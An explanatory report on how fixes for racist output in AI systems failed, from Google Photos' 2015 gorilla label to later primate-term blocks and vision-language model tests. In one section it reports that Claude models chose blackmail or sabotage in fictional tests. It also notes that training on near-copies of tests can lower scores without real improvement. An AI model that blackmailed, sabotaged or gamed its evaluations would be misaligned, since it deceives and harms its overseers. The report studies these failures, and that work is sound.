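# When fixes for racism in AI systems went wrong: public incidents from Google Photos (2015) to 2026

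## How a system learns a rule about race, and what a fix can change

AI developers have tried for more than a decade to keep their products from producing racist output. Several of their fixes failed publicly because they also affected cases that nobody had considered. The best-known incidents are Google Photos labelling two Black people as gorillas in 2015 and Google's Gemini generating images of racially varied Nazis and Founding Fathers in February 2024.

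These systems learn from training examples, and their developers can check them on only a limited number of cases. Generalisation is how a system applies what it learned to cases it has not seen. A fix for racism has to generalise too, because a developer corrects the errors that users reported and the correction then affects millions of requests that nobody has looked at.

### Learning from labelled examples

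A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as comments into "hateful" and "harmless". Engineers once wrote the sorting rules by hand. Most modern classifiers use deep learning, in which a model learns from examples how to represent the data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). People attach the right answer, or label, to each training example. The model turns the example into numbers, passes them through layers of connected units and produces a score for each category. An algorithm compares the scores with the label and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the early layers of an image model may respond to edges and the later ones to faces or objects. Training produces whichever features help reduce the error on the examples, without anyone choosing them.

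This procedure contains no definition of racism. In an invented example, a company trains a comment filter on 100 comments. Fifty are hateful, and 45 of those contain the word "black". Of the 50 harmless comments, 2 contain it. The rule "flag comments containing black" catches 45 hateful comments and passes 48 harmless ones, so it gets 93 of 100 right. The company then sells the filter to a chess forum, where players often discuss the black pieces. Of 1,000 comments there, all harmless, 300 contain the word, and the filter wrongly flags all 300. Its error rate on harmless comments has risen from 4% to 30%.

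The word "black" acts here as a proxy, an easily detected feature that a system uses instead of the concept it was meant to learn. Other rules fit the same 100 comments equally well. For example, if none of the comments mentions chess, the rule "flag black, unless bishop or pawn appears too" also scores 93. The two rules behave very differently on the chess forum, but the company can't tell from the training score which one its system learned. The rule the company wanted, "flag comments that attack people for their race", might score 100, but it takes far more learning than spotting a single word.

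*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The paper shows, with examples from computer vision, language processing and medicine, that these predictors can behave very differently in use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcuts" for rules like the chess filter's, which do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions.

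Real comment data have the same tilt as the invented example, but it is much milder. In the data that *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) examines, 33,833 of the 226,234 comments that mention an identity group are toxic (about 15%), compared with 12,202 of the 178,896 that mention none (about 7%). *SS-BERT* (2021) recounts that earlier researchers blamed this kind of imbalance for classifiers treating the names of groups as signs of toxicity in themselves. A human moderator told to remove hate does not need a separate warning about chess. According to *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024), people and learning systems differ because people generalise largely by abstraction, while learning systems generalise from patterns in data.

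### Misgeneralisation and goal misgeneralisation

The chess filter is a case of misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a rule that fits the training examples but departs from what the developers meant. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this formally. It can occur when two settings of a model's weights both perform well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Which setting training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and its training method to favour some rules over others.

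Those leanings are hard to predict. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect models to prefer proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. This is plausible but leaves open what counts as easy. They rewarded an agent, a program that takes actions in an environment, for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they later offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, choosing by colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 agents in other mazes and found that shape usually influenced them more than colour. Since results can be opposite even in toy mazes, a developer should not expect to guess which feature of a comment or a face a large model will rely on.

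Goal misgeneralisation is narrower. The system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin, but during training going right earned the same amount. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

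Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model. They gave Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns and then calculates a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?" before answering 8. It added correctly, but it carried over the step of requesting values, which was right in every example it had seen, to a problem where that step made no sense.

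A model meets their definition if it appears to be competently pursuing some other task and could do the intended task after a little extra tuning. It need not contain a goal or a desire. Langosco and colleagues concede, though, that ability and goal are hard to separate in ordinary classifiers. "Misgeneralisation" is the safer word for a comment filter, and the narrower "goal misgeneralisation" suits agents and chatbots better.

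### Post-training and hidden instructions

A chatbot learns its rules at more stages than a filter does. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which gives it broad information but no particular way of behaving. They then shape its behaviour with more training, called post-training. Bengio and colleagues describe two common forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those that people dislike.

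Ratings can be ambiguous in the same way as the 100 comments. Suppose raters mark down every racist answer, but the conversations they rate never include an innocent question about race. A model's answers would then get the same ratings whether it followed the rule "do not demean people" or "avoid the subject of race". If it learns the avoidance rule, it will decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal.

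The effects of post-training can also spread well beyond its examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on computer code with security holes began to give toxic answers to general questions. Insecure code presented as teaching material did not have this effect, which suggests that the apparent purpose of the examples mattered as well as their content. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model on 99 statements of support for sports teams from the American South and another on 98 for teams from coastal states. Both copies then gave noticeably different political answers from the original. This suggests that tuning on a narrow subject can change answers on other subjects, but it is thin evidence for any particular mechanism. The copies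 did not move left and right as Terry had predicted, and he acknowledges that they may partly have become less coherent.

Once the model is trained, the company builds it into a product and usually adds a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. Image generators often also use prompt rewriting, in which software changes a user's request before it reaches the image model. The rewriting may include a diversity instruction, which is text or tuning that tells an image generator to vary the race or gender of the people it draws. A user who types "a nurse" may then get an image generated from "a South Asian male nurse". Such an instruction is short and omits most of the exceptions a person would recognize from common sense, so the model has to infer them from what it learned in training.

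### Three faults that look alike

A filter might delete a chess player's harmless comment, "Black gets slaughtered on the queenside." The player would see only that the comment was gone, but at least three different faults could explain the deletion.

The filter may be unable to distinguish talk about chess from talk about people. It may be able to distinguish them but have learned the wrong rule, so that the word "black" alone triggers deletion. Or the operator may have written "delete any comment that describes violence against black", and the filter correctly followed that badly written instruction.

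Shah and colleagues distinguish between what developers want, the blueprint they build from and how the resulting system behaves. A bad instruction is a gap between what developers want and the blueprint, while a wrongly learned rule is a gap between the blueprint and the system's behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both can occur in the same system, when developers state a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

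Identifying the cause of a failure matters because a fix for one fault can make another worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when agents that plan ahead have the wrong goal, a better understanding of the world lets them pursue it more competently. Similarly, training an image generator to depict many kinds of faces accurately helps if it could not do so before. But if the problem is an instruction to vary race in every picture, the improved model will carry out that instruction more convincingly.

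Outputs alone can mislead an investigator about what a model can do. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model with two personas and gave it identical multiple-choice questions under two headings, A and B. Each persona answered under one heading and refused under the other. They then rewarded correct answers under heading A only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under heading A and fell from 40% to zero under heading B. The model could answer the B questions, but training had selected the persona that refused them, so someone who saw only those responses would wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability.

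Even experts sometimes cannot tell whether a model misapplied what it learned or did what it was trained to do. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and did the same with harmful ones. They also note that OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, in which case the model was doing what the ratings rewarded.

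Some checks help. A company can remove the hidden instruction and repeat the request, or briefly tune the model on a few correct cases and see whether the ability appears at once. Outsiders rarely have access to the instructions or the weights. They can ask a chatbot directly whether the sentence is about chess, but a right answer only rules out the first explanation.

### Where a fix can act

Developers can intervene at four points. They can add, remove or reweight examples in the training data, train an existing model further to change its weights, rewrite its hidden instructions, or filter its output. Surveys of bias research divide the field similarly, by stage of work. *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, separates methods that act before training, during training, while the model generates an answer, and afterwards.

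Sorting fixes by stage, however, does not show whether a fix changes what the system has learned. That survey puts changes to training data and changes to prompts in the same group, although new data can alter what a model learns and a new prompt does not change its weights. Sorting fixes by what they change is more useful for judging them. A suppression fix blocks an output, label, word or topic without changing what the system has learned. A representational fix changes what the system has learned so that it tells the relevant cases apart.

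Both are possible for the chess filter. As a suppression fix, the company could set the filter never to act on the word "black". All 300 chess comments would reappear within minutes. On the original 100 comments, though, the filter would flag nothing. It would get only 50 right and let through the 45 hateful comments it used to catch.

As a representational fix, the company could add 43 harmless comments that contain "black" and retrain. The word would then appear in 45 hateful and 45 harmless comments, and the old rule would score only 93 of 143, or 65%. Training would have to produce a better rule, but not necessarily the right one. If all 43 new comments are about chess, the rule "flag black unless chess terms appear" scores 136 of 143, or 95%, and the filter will still delete remarks about black coffee. Shah and colleagues make the general point that more varied training data is a natural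 remedy for misgeneralisation, but developers have to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter.

Suppression is attractive mainly because it can be introduced quickly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that methods that act on finished text, such as word detection, handle certain kinds of biased content effectively and accurately but often slow the system down.

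Changing a model's weights also does not guarantee that the bias is gone from its internal representations. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined a language model before and after training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. The toxic output stopped, but each weight had moved only slightly, and the parts of the model that produced toxicity were still there. The model had learned to bypass them, and the researchers could easily switch them back on. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) found much the same with gender in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. After researchers removed the component that measured gender, words that had been strongly biased still clustered together. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), stronger correction of a model's predictions made the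 bias easier to extract from its internal representations. That study dealt with quirks of data sets, however, and not with prejudice about people.

Better training examples can have a larger effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. Training on about 10,000 cases similar to the tests, in which the model behaved well, cut the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers produced those answers by adding instructions to the system prompt, then deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned from the answers without seeing the instructions.

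Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement even though the conversations were not much like the tests. Training on near-copies of the tests could lower the measured rate without improving the model on separate checks. A developer who tests a fix only on the errors that prompted it may therefore believe it changed what the model has learned when it only suppressed those errors. Anthropic was studying its own models, and none of the tests concerned race.

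## 2015: Google Photos labels two Black people as gorillas

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. It stored users' pictures and automatically sorted them into folders, such as one for dogs and another for birthday parties. Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People 'Gorillas'* (2015) recounts that executives demonstrated searches for the Eiffel Tower and for particular dog breeds when they unveiled it. In ordinary use, the app also mistook dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps, and labelled a picture of a bloody elbow "food".

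### Jacky Alciné's complaint

On the evening of Sunday 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old Black software developer in Brooklyn, was looking through his pictures in Google Photos. In WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), he recalls that the app had correctly identified his brother's graduation but had labelled a series of concert photos of him and a friend, a Black woman, "gorilla". Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, gives a slightly different account, in which Alciné opened a link from a friend and found a "gorillas" folder. It held more than 80 photos he had taken of a Black friend nearly a year earlier, at a concert in Prospect Park.

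Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. Within about two hours, Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social network Google+, asked for permission to examine his account. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015) reproduces much of their exchange. Alciné wrote that the error affected only his photos with this friend, and that two of those photos came up in searches for "gorilla" and "gorillas". Zunger passed this to the Photos team and later reported that the app should no longer be making folders with that label. He added that searches were "mostly fixed" but could still return photos in which the system had not detected a face. WNYC says that Google resolved the matter within 14 hours.

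On 1 July, a Google representative emailed the news agency AFP to say that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to The Express Tribune's *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'* (2015). Google removed the gorilla label and the ability to search for gorillas, which Time.Graphics describes as a temporary step. The company said it was still working out exactly how the error had happened. In the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Zunger says Google was working on longer-term fixes concerning "words to be careful about in photos of people" and better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

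### How a photo of a person can get an animal's label

*Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) explains how Google built a photo search that it launched two years before the app. The 2015 model may have differed, but the basic steps are standard for this kind of classifier.

Rosenberg's team started with about 2,000 categories and kept the 1,100 that the system identified most precisely. The team trained the network on 5,000 web images per category. To score a category, the network's last layer multiplies each feature found in the photo by a weight and adds up the results. The app shows a label if its score passes a threshold.

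In an invented example, the "gorilla" category uses only three features, each measured from 0 to 1. A dark face has a weight of +3, foliage +2 and clothing −4. The network multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 2. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−total), turns this total into a score between 0 and 100%. The app shows the label if the score is 80% or above.

| Photo taken in a park | Dark face | Foliage | Clothing | Total | Score for "gorilla" |
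|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned woman, dim light | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Same woman, bright light | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 29% |
| Light-skinned woman, dim light | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 35% |

Only the first photo gets the label. The dim light hides the woman's clothes, which were the main evidence against "gorilla", and the network relies too heavily on the darkness of the face. Training would normally correct this, because every dimly lit photo of a Black person in the training set would produce an error and the algorithm would reduce the weight of +3. But if the set contains hardly any such photos, the weight stays the same and the network still does well on its training examples. Real networks have far more features, most without an obvious name, but the same thing can happen.

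Photos from one evening also share lighting, background and faces, so they tend to get similar scores. This may be why the app mislabelled a whole series of Alciné's pictures rather than just one.

Personal albums make the problem worse because they contain many people and very few gorillas. Suppose that 10 million personal photos include 100 of gorillas and 5 million of people. A classifier that finds every gorilla but also applies the label "gorilla" to just one in 50,000 photos of people would mislabel 100 photos of people, which is half of all the photos with that label. Rosenberg reported that his network performed well on personal photos despite having learned from web images, but a network can perform well overall and still do badly on one rare label.

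### What is known about the causes

The most direct evidence comes from two former Google employees who worked on the technology. They told The New York Times (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023) that Google had not put enough photos of Black people in its training collection, and that the system confused darker-skinned people with gorillas as a result. They also said the company had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its release. The article does not name them or give figures for the training set.

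Google's public statements fit this account but don't confirm it. Zunger acknowledged a weakness when he promised better recognition for dark-skinned faces, but he didn't explain its cause. In 2023 a Google spokesman told The New York Times that the company had improved its technology partly by "diversifying our image datasets".

Training data can cause such an error even without a shortage of photos. Metz describes a case at Clarifai, a New York start-up that was building a pornography filter in 2017. The company trained it on images from pornography sites and harmless pictures from stock photo services. White people dominated the harmless pictures but not the pornography, so the filter was learning to treat Black people as pornographic. Skin colour had become a proxy, like the word "black" in the chess filter. Clarifai could have had plenty of photos of Black people and still had this problem,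 because it came from how those photos were divided between the two sets. The former Google employees described a shortage, and no evidence suggests that Google's gorilla pictures had a comparable skew.

Zunger also said that the system had mistaken people of other races for animals. Rao (2015), in *ICYMI*, quotes his 30 June tweet that until recently it "was confusing white faces with dogs and seals". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports him saying that Google had earlier had trouble with people of all races being tagged as dogs, and with poor lighting and low resolution. This is compatible with the former employees' account, since a system that is bad at separating people from animals will probably do worst on the people who appear least in its training photos. The words "until recently" suggest that Google had noticed and reduced the errors on white faces before June. It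 may have found those errors first because its staff and test photos were mostly white, but Zunger did not say so.

The role of lighting in Alciné's photos is an inference. They came from a concert, where the light may well have been dim, but none of the accounts includes an analysis of the pictures. A later case at another company makes the idea more plausible. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching for "dog" in Apple's photo app and getting a black-and-white portrait of his Ghanaian grandmother. He had emphasised her dark skin against her white shirt, and he suspects that this contrast confused the software. His library contained several images of her, but the error affected only this one, as one would expect if contrast mattered, though a single photo can't establish that it did.

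The former employees complained of too few testers, but the newspaper does not quote them on how many testers were Black, which could matter more. Suppose the error appears in the albums of one Black user in 100 and of nobody else. If 4 of 200 testers are Black, the chance that any of them encounters it is about 4%, compared with about 33% if 40 are Black. Google did catch a similar fault in testing some years later, when its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals. A person familiar with the incident told The New York Times that Google rushed to fix the problem before users had access to the product.

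### Why the system treated this error like any other

Training reduces a measure of error, and a common formula for that error penalizes a wrong label more the higher it scored. In the invented example, "gorilla" scored 82% on a photo of a woman, which gives a penalty of −ln(1 − 0.82), or about 1.7. The penalty is the same if "poodle" scores 82% on a photo of a terrier, because the formula doesn't account for who might be hurt. Google did not publish the formula behind the 2015 app, so we can only infer that it penalized such mistakes equally. But Zunger's plan to identify "words to be careful about" suggests that the launch version had no adequate safeguard against hurtful labels.

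Developers can guard more strictly against a particular error. They could multiply the training penalty for labelling a person "gorilla" by 1,000, or require a score of 99% before the app shows that label. The higher threshold would have hidden the wrong label in the example, but it would also hide the correct label on any photo of a gorilla that scored below 99%. The larger penalty works only if the training set includes photos of people that the model mislabels as gorillas, so a shortage of photos of Black people would weaken this remedy too.

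Someone also has to anticipate the error. A system with 1,100 categories could mistake one for another in about 1.2 million ways, almost all of them harmless. The offensive mistakes have little in common that a computer could detect in the pictures. WNYC reports that the photo service Flickr had tagged concentration camps as "jungle gyms", an error that no list of racial insults would have covered. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, told the programme that people would have to explain to the machine why specific mistakes matter, using "thousands or millions of examples". He left it to companies to decide whether to use technology that would make such mistakes.

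Google's engineers had instead judged errors by how reasonable they seemed. Rosenberg counted it as a strength of the 2013 system that its mistakes "often seemed quite reasonable to people", such as taking a donkey for a dog, whereas other systems might take a tree for a dog. This standard is based on how far a label is from the picture and doesn't account for what the label means to the person in it. Business Insider quotes Babak Hodjat, chief scientist at the AI company Sentient Technologies, as saying that people pay close attention to certain differences because of their culture, and that machine learning systems would need much more context to do the same.

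The classifier's error therefore had a different origin from a racist's insult, although both use the same word. Alciné told WNYC that people had historically compared Black people to apes to describe them as creatures, and he linked these comparisons to slavery. A racist chooses the word because of that meaning, whereas the classifier had learned from pictures, which carried none of this history. Rosenberg's system used a code for each thing instead of a word, so the animal and the car called "jaguar" had separate codes. The output also depended on details that would make no difference to a racist, such as the brightness of the photo. A brighter photo of the same person might have got the right label. An earlier version of the classifier had mistaken white people for seals.

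The error still had to do with race. The insult was just as hurtful to Alciné, and people at Google had decided which photos to collect and how to test the app. He wrote on Twitter that he understood how such errors happen and was more concerned with why, and he asked the BBC what images and people Google had used in the initial training. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* places the incident in a history of "discriminatory and racist outputs" from Google's image labelling. If the former employees are right, the app could produce a racist insult without anyone intending it because of whom the company had left out of its training data.

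### Blocking a word or removing a label

Zunger's proposed list of words and the removal of the gorilla label are both suppression fixes, but the list could have blocked much less than removing the label did. The app might have hidden "gorilla" only in photos that also contained a person, so users could still find their zoo pictures. But the app would have had to detect the person, which it had failed to do. Zunger's update to Alciné suggests that the first repair had this problem, since the photos that still came up in searches were those with no detected face.

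A repair that relied on face detection would probably have missed the people most at risk from the original error. Metz writes that in October 2016, Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to get a different face detection system to track her, and it responded only when she put on a white mask. Removing the label throughout the app avoided relying on face detection, but it also meant that users could no longer find photos of actual gorillas. Journalists who tested the app years later found that this was still true.

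## 2015 to 2026: the gorilla label stays off

When Google removed the gorilla label from Photos in 2015, it promised longer-term fixes. In 2018 the magazine Wired checked on them by running 40,000 images containing animals through the app. New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) reports that the app was good at finding pandas, poodles and many other animals, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the company was still blocking several primate terms, and said that image labelling was "nowhere near perfect".

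### A list of words

Wired's searches of the app returned baboons, gibbons and marmosets. They also returned capuchin and colobus monkeys, but only if the search left out the word "monkey". The block was therefore on the word, since a model that couldn't recognise a capuchin would have missed it under either name. According to AI Incident Database's *Two years later, Google solves 'racist algorithm' problem by purging 'gorilla' label*, Google had removed "gorilla" from both searches and image tags.

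Google's developers chose which words to block, so the missing zoo pictures are not a case of misgeneralisation. Unlike the makers of the chess filter, anyone at Google who read the list could have predicted which searches would fail. They could also have noticed that the list omitted "baboon", which is just as insulting a label for a Black person as "gorilla" and which the app was still using in 2018.

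Wired's searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of men and women of any race. Google's confirmation concerned primate terms, and New York Magazine gives no technical explanation for this result. The search software may have learned that "black" usually describes a style of photograph, or Google may have decided not to label people by race, which would have left photographic style as the only match.

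There would have been an argument for such a decision. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that software which sorts people into social groups by appearance reinforces the idea that such groups are natural and fixed. Removing the group labels avoids this, but it can also erase the group by implying that its members are not worth recognising. A Black user who searched for "black woman" and got old monochrome portraits of white women could reasonably complain of erasure.

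MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) reports that Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service that Google offers to other businesses, tagged gorillas correctly at the time. Google therefore had a model that could recognise gorillas, but chose to keep the label blocked in Photos.

### Insults that a word list misses

Facebook had a similar failure three years later. In June 2020 the Daily Mail uploaded a video of an encounter between a white man and a group of Black men. Facebook's software asked viewers whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". According to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021), The New York Times reported on the prompt in September 2021. Facebook apologised, disabled its topic recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause. Inquirer Technology's *Facebook mistakenly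 labels black men 'primates'* (2021) quotes the company calling it a "clearly unacceptable error".

Facebook's fix was blunter than Google's. It stopped all topic recommendations to suppress one, but it worked before anyone knew the cause. A list like Google's would not have helped, because the four words Wired found blocked did not include "primates".

AlgorithmWatch found the same gap in image labelling. A Berlin lawyer had noticed that his iPhone filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". When the organisation slightly altered one of the images, the label disappeared. It then ran both versions through Google Vision, Google's online labelling service, which applied the label "Mammals" only to the version with darker-skinned characters. Adding a dark overlay to the skin of other cartoon characters usually produced an animal label too. A Google director called the result "unacceptable"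 and said several teams were looking into it.

These were cartoons, and the iPhone was erratic, having also labelled a white colleague's children "Animal". But the overlay changed little except skin colour, so the result is fairly good evidence that Google's service still associated dark skin with animals. Blocking the word "gorilla" would not remove that association, which could still appear through any broader label in use.

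### The New York Times test of 2023

In May 2023 The New York Times tested four companies' photo apps on 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. It also tested Google Lens, which searches the web using a photo instead of words.

| Product | Result for gorillas | Result for other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Nothing | Found most, including lemurs, but no monkeys or other apes |
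| Apple Photos | Only images containing the written word, such as one of Gorilla Tape | Found most, including lemurs, but few other primates |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Nothing for any animal |
| Amazon Photos | An assortment of primates | Similarly mixed results |
| Google Lens | Photos of other gorillas, but no name | Suggested a dog's likely breed, but named none of the apes or monkeys tried |

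Searches for gorillas returned no results in Google Photos or OneDrive. OneDrive's search failed for every animal, so the missing gorillas had nothing to do with race. Google Photos' search failed only for monkeys and apes, and Google spokesman Michael Marconi confirmed that this was deliberate. Apple's pattern was almost the same as Google's, which suggests a similar block, but Apple declined to comment.

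Google's block also seems to have widened. Photos could find baboons in 2018 but not in 2023, although the two tests used different pictures, so the comparison is not exact. Marconi described the policy as covering anything the app might label a monkey or ape. That fits with lemurs still being searchable, since they are primates but neither monkeys nor apes.

The Lens result is the most informative about the underlying model. Wired had found in 2018 that Lens could not identify a gorilla. In 2023 Lens still gave no name, but when shown a gorilla it returned other gorillas as "visual matches", photos it scored as similar. To do that, the software has to represent gorillas in a way that sets them apart from most other things, so it could recognize them even though it did not name them.

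The results from Lens and Cloud Vision make it very likely that searches in Photos came up empty because the product blocked them, not because it couldn't recognise gorillas. They don't show that Google had fixed the original fault, since a classifier can recognise every gorilla and still mislabel some people. Photos may also run on a different model from the other two products.

### The case for the block

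Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, joined the company after the 2015 incident and worked with the Photos team. She told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label, "at least for a while". She weighed how often anyone needs to find a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype. Marconi gave the same reason in 2023, saying the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

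Mitchell added that Google has so many users that even a fault affecting one in a billion will come to light. The arithmetic supports her, because the expected number of wrong labels is the number of photos multiplied by the error rate. The table applies several invented error rates to one billion photos of people. The last column gives the number of test photos that Google would have to label without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true error rate was no higher than the one listed. That number is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

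| People labelled "gorilla" | Expected errors in a billion photos | Chance of at least one | Error-free test photos needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | Almost 100% | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% | 3 billion |
| 1 in 20 billion | 0.05 | 5% | 60 billion |

A classifier that makes this mistake once in a million photos would be extremely accurate by ordinary standards, but it would still produce 1,000 insulting labels. To have a good chance of producing none, Google would need an error rate so low that it could hardly test for it. This calculation treats each photo as independent, but real errors cluster, as they did in Alciné's photos. If every affected user had 80 mislabelled photos, 1,000 errors would hurt only about a dozen people, but a screenshot from one of them would be enough to cause another scandal.

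The benefit of the label is small for any one user but not in total. Aspinall (2024) wrote in *Improved search in Google Photos* that nearly half a billion people search in the app each month. If one in 10,000 of them looks for a monkey or ape, the block causes about 50,000 failed searches a month. Suppose users also add a billion photos of people each month, or about two for each person who searches. If the error rate is one in 100 million, the block prevents 10 wrong labels a month, so it is worthwhile if one insulting label does more harm than 5,000 failed searches. If the error rate is one in a million, the block prevents 1,000 wrong labels, and the threshold falls to 50 failed searches.

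Many people would readily accept the second trade but might argue about the first. A failed search is a minor annoyance, since the user can still scroll to the photos from the zoo. The case for the block therefore depends heavily on an error rate that outsiders don't know.

### The case against it

Mitchell defended the removal as a temporary measure, but by 2023 it had lasted eight years. The New York Times reports no error rate at which Google would restore the label, and without such a target, Google has no obligation to do so. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated to the newspaper that Google and Apple might already be able to tell primates from people but feared for their reputations if the feature failed again. If he is right, better technology won't bring the label back, because a single error could still attract bad publicity.

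The block also prevents outsiders from verifying any repair. With the label switched off, Photos will not call a person a gorilla whether Google has fixed the model or not. Wired tested Photos with 40,000 images of animals, which showed what users had lost but could not have detected the original error. Researchers showed in other systems between 2018 and 2020 that retraining can reduce errors of this kind, but nobody outside Google can tell how much it has done so in Photos. Alciné told the New York Times that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." The newspaper notes that Google worked on the technology internally but never let users judge the results.

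Ordóñez also objected that people use computer vision for more serious tasks than sorting holiday pictures. "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" he asked. A suppression fix protects only the product it is in. If a company uses the same model in a security camera or sells it to other businesses, the model still confuses people with animals, and users of the photo app can no longer notice the error and complain.

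The right choice may also differ between products. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the developers of a social media platform might remove labels that could demean a group, while those who write image descriptions for blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than an occasional wrong label. Google Photos is closer to the first case, because most of its users can see their own pictures. A zoo or wildlife charity sorting its archive would lose far more from a missing gorilla label than the average family does.

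Google could answer the objection about verification without restoring the label for users. It could turn on "gorilla" in a private test, run the model on a large and varied set of photos of people, and publish the error rate for each skin tone. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) already offers a method, with harmful mislabelling of people as one of three proposed standard measures for image models. Google does not appear to have released such error rates for Photos.

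### What tests of other models suggest

Nobody seems to have systematically tested primate searches in Google Photos since the May 2023 test. But researchers have tested models that anyone can download, mostly vision-language models. These score how well a picture matches any phrase, so they can sort photos into any categories a tester writes down.

Their error rates vary widely. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP, one of the best-known of these models, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). When they included "animal", "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "orangutan" among the possible labels for photos of people, CLIP assigned one of the four to 4.9% of the images. People under 20 were especially likely to get an animal or crime-related label, and adding "child" as an option drastically reduced this. *DataComp* (2023) reports a similar test on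 newer models, in which the probability of a non-human label was at most 0.1% for any group.

In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024), by contrast, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues at Meta found very high rates of harmful labels. They cropped faces from videos of more than 5,500 people in seven countries and had the models rank about 1,000 labels, most of them for objects and animals. They counted a result as harmful if at least three of the top five labels were on a list of 18 primates plus "pig" and "cockroach". On average, this happened to 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with lighter skin. For BLIP-2, a newer model than CLIP, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%.

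These numbers are high in large part because of how the test was designed. Only two of the labels, "people" and "face", plainly described a person. Once a model had ranked those first and second, it had to fill the other three places from the rest of the list, where a monkey was a closer match for a human face than an object such as a toaster. A photo app has many more labels that suit a person, and it can show none if the scores are low. BLIP-2 gave its harmful labels low scores, so a threshold would have hidden many of them.

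Everyone was tested against the same list, so the test does not explain the gap between skin tones. Poor lighting or an awkward pose may account for some of the errors, but about 4% of the participants got a harmful result in every video. Face masks sharply reduced the harmful labels, which suggests that the models relied on the mouth and nose as well as skin colour.

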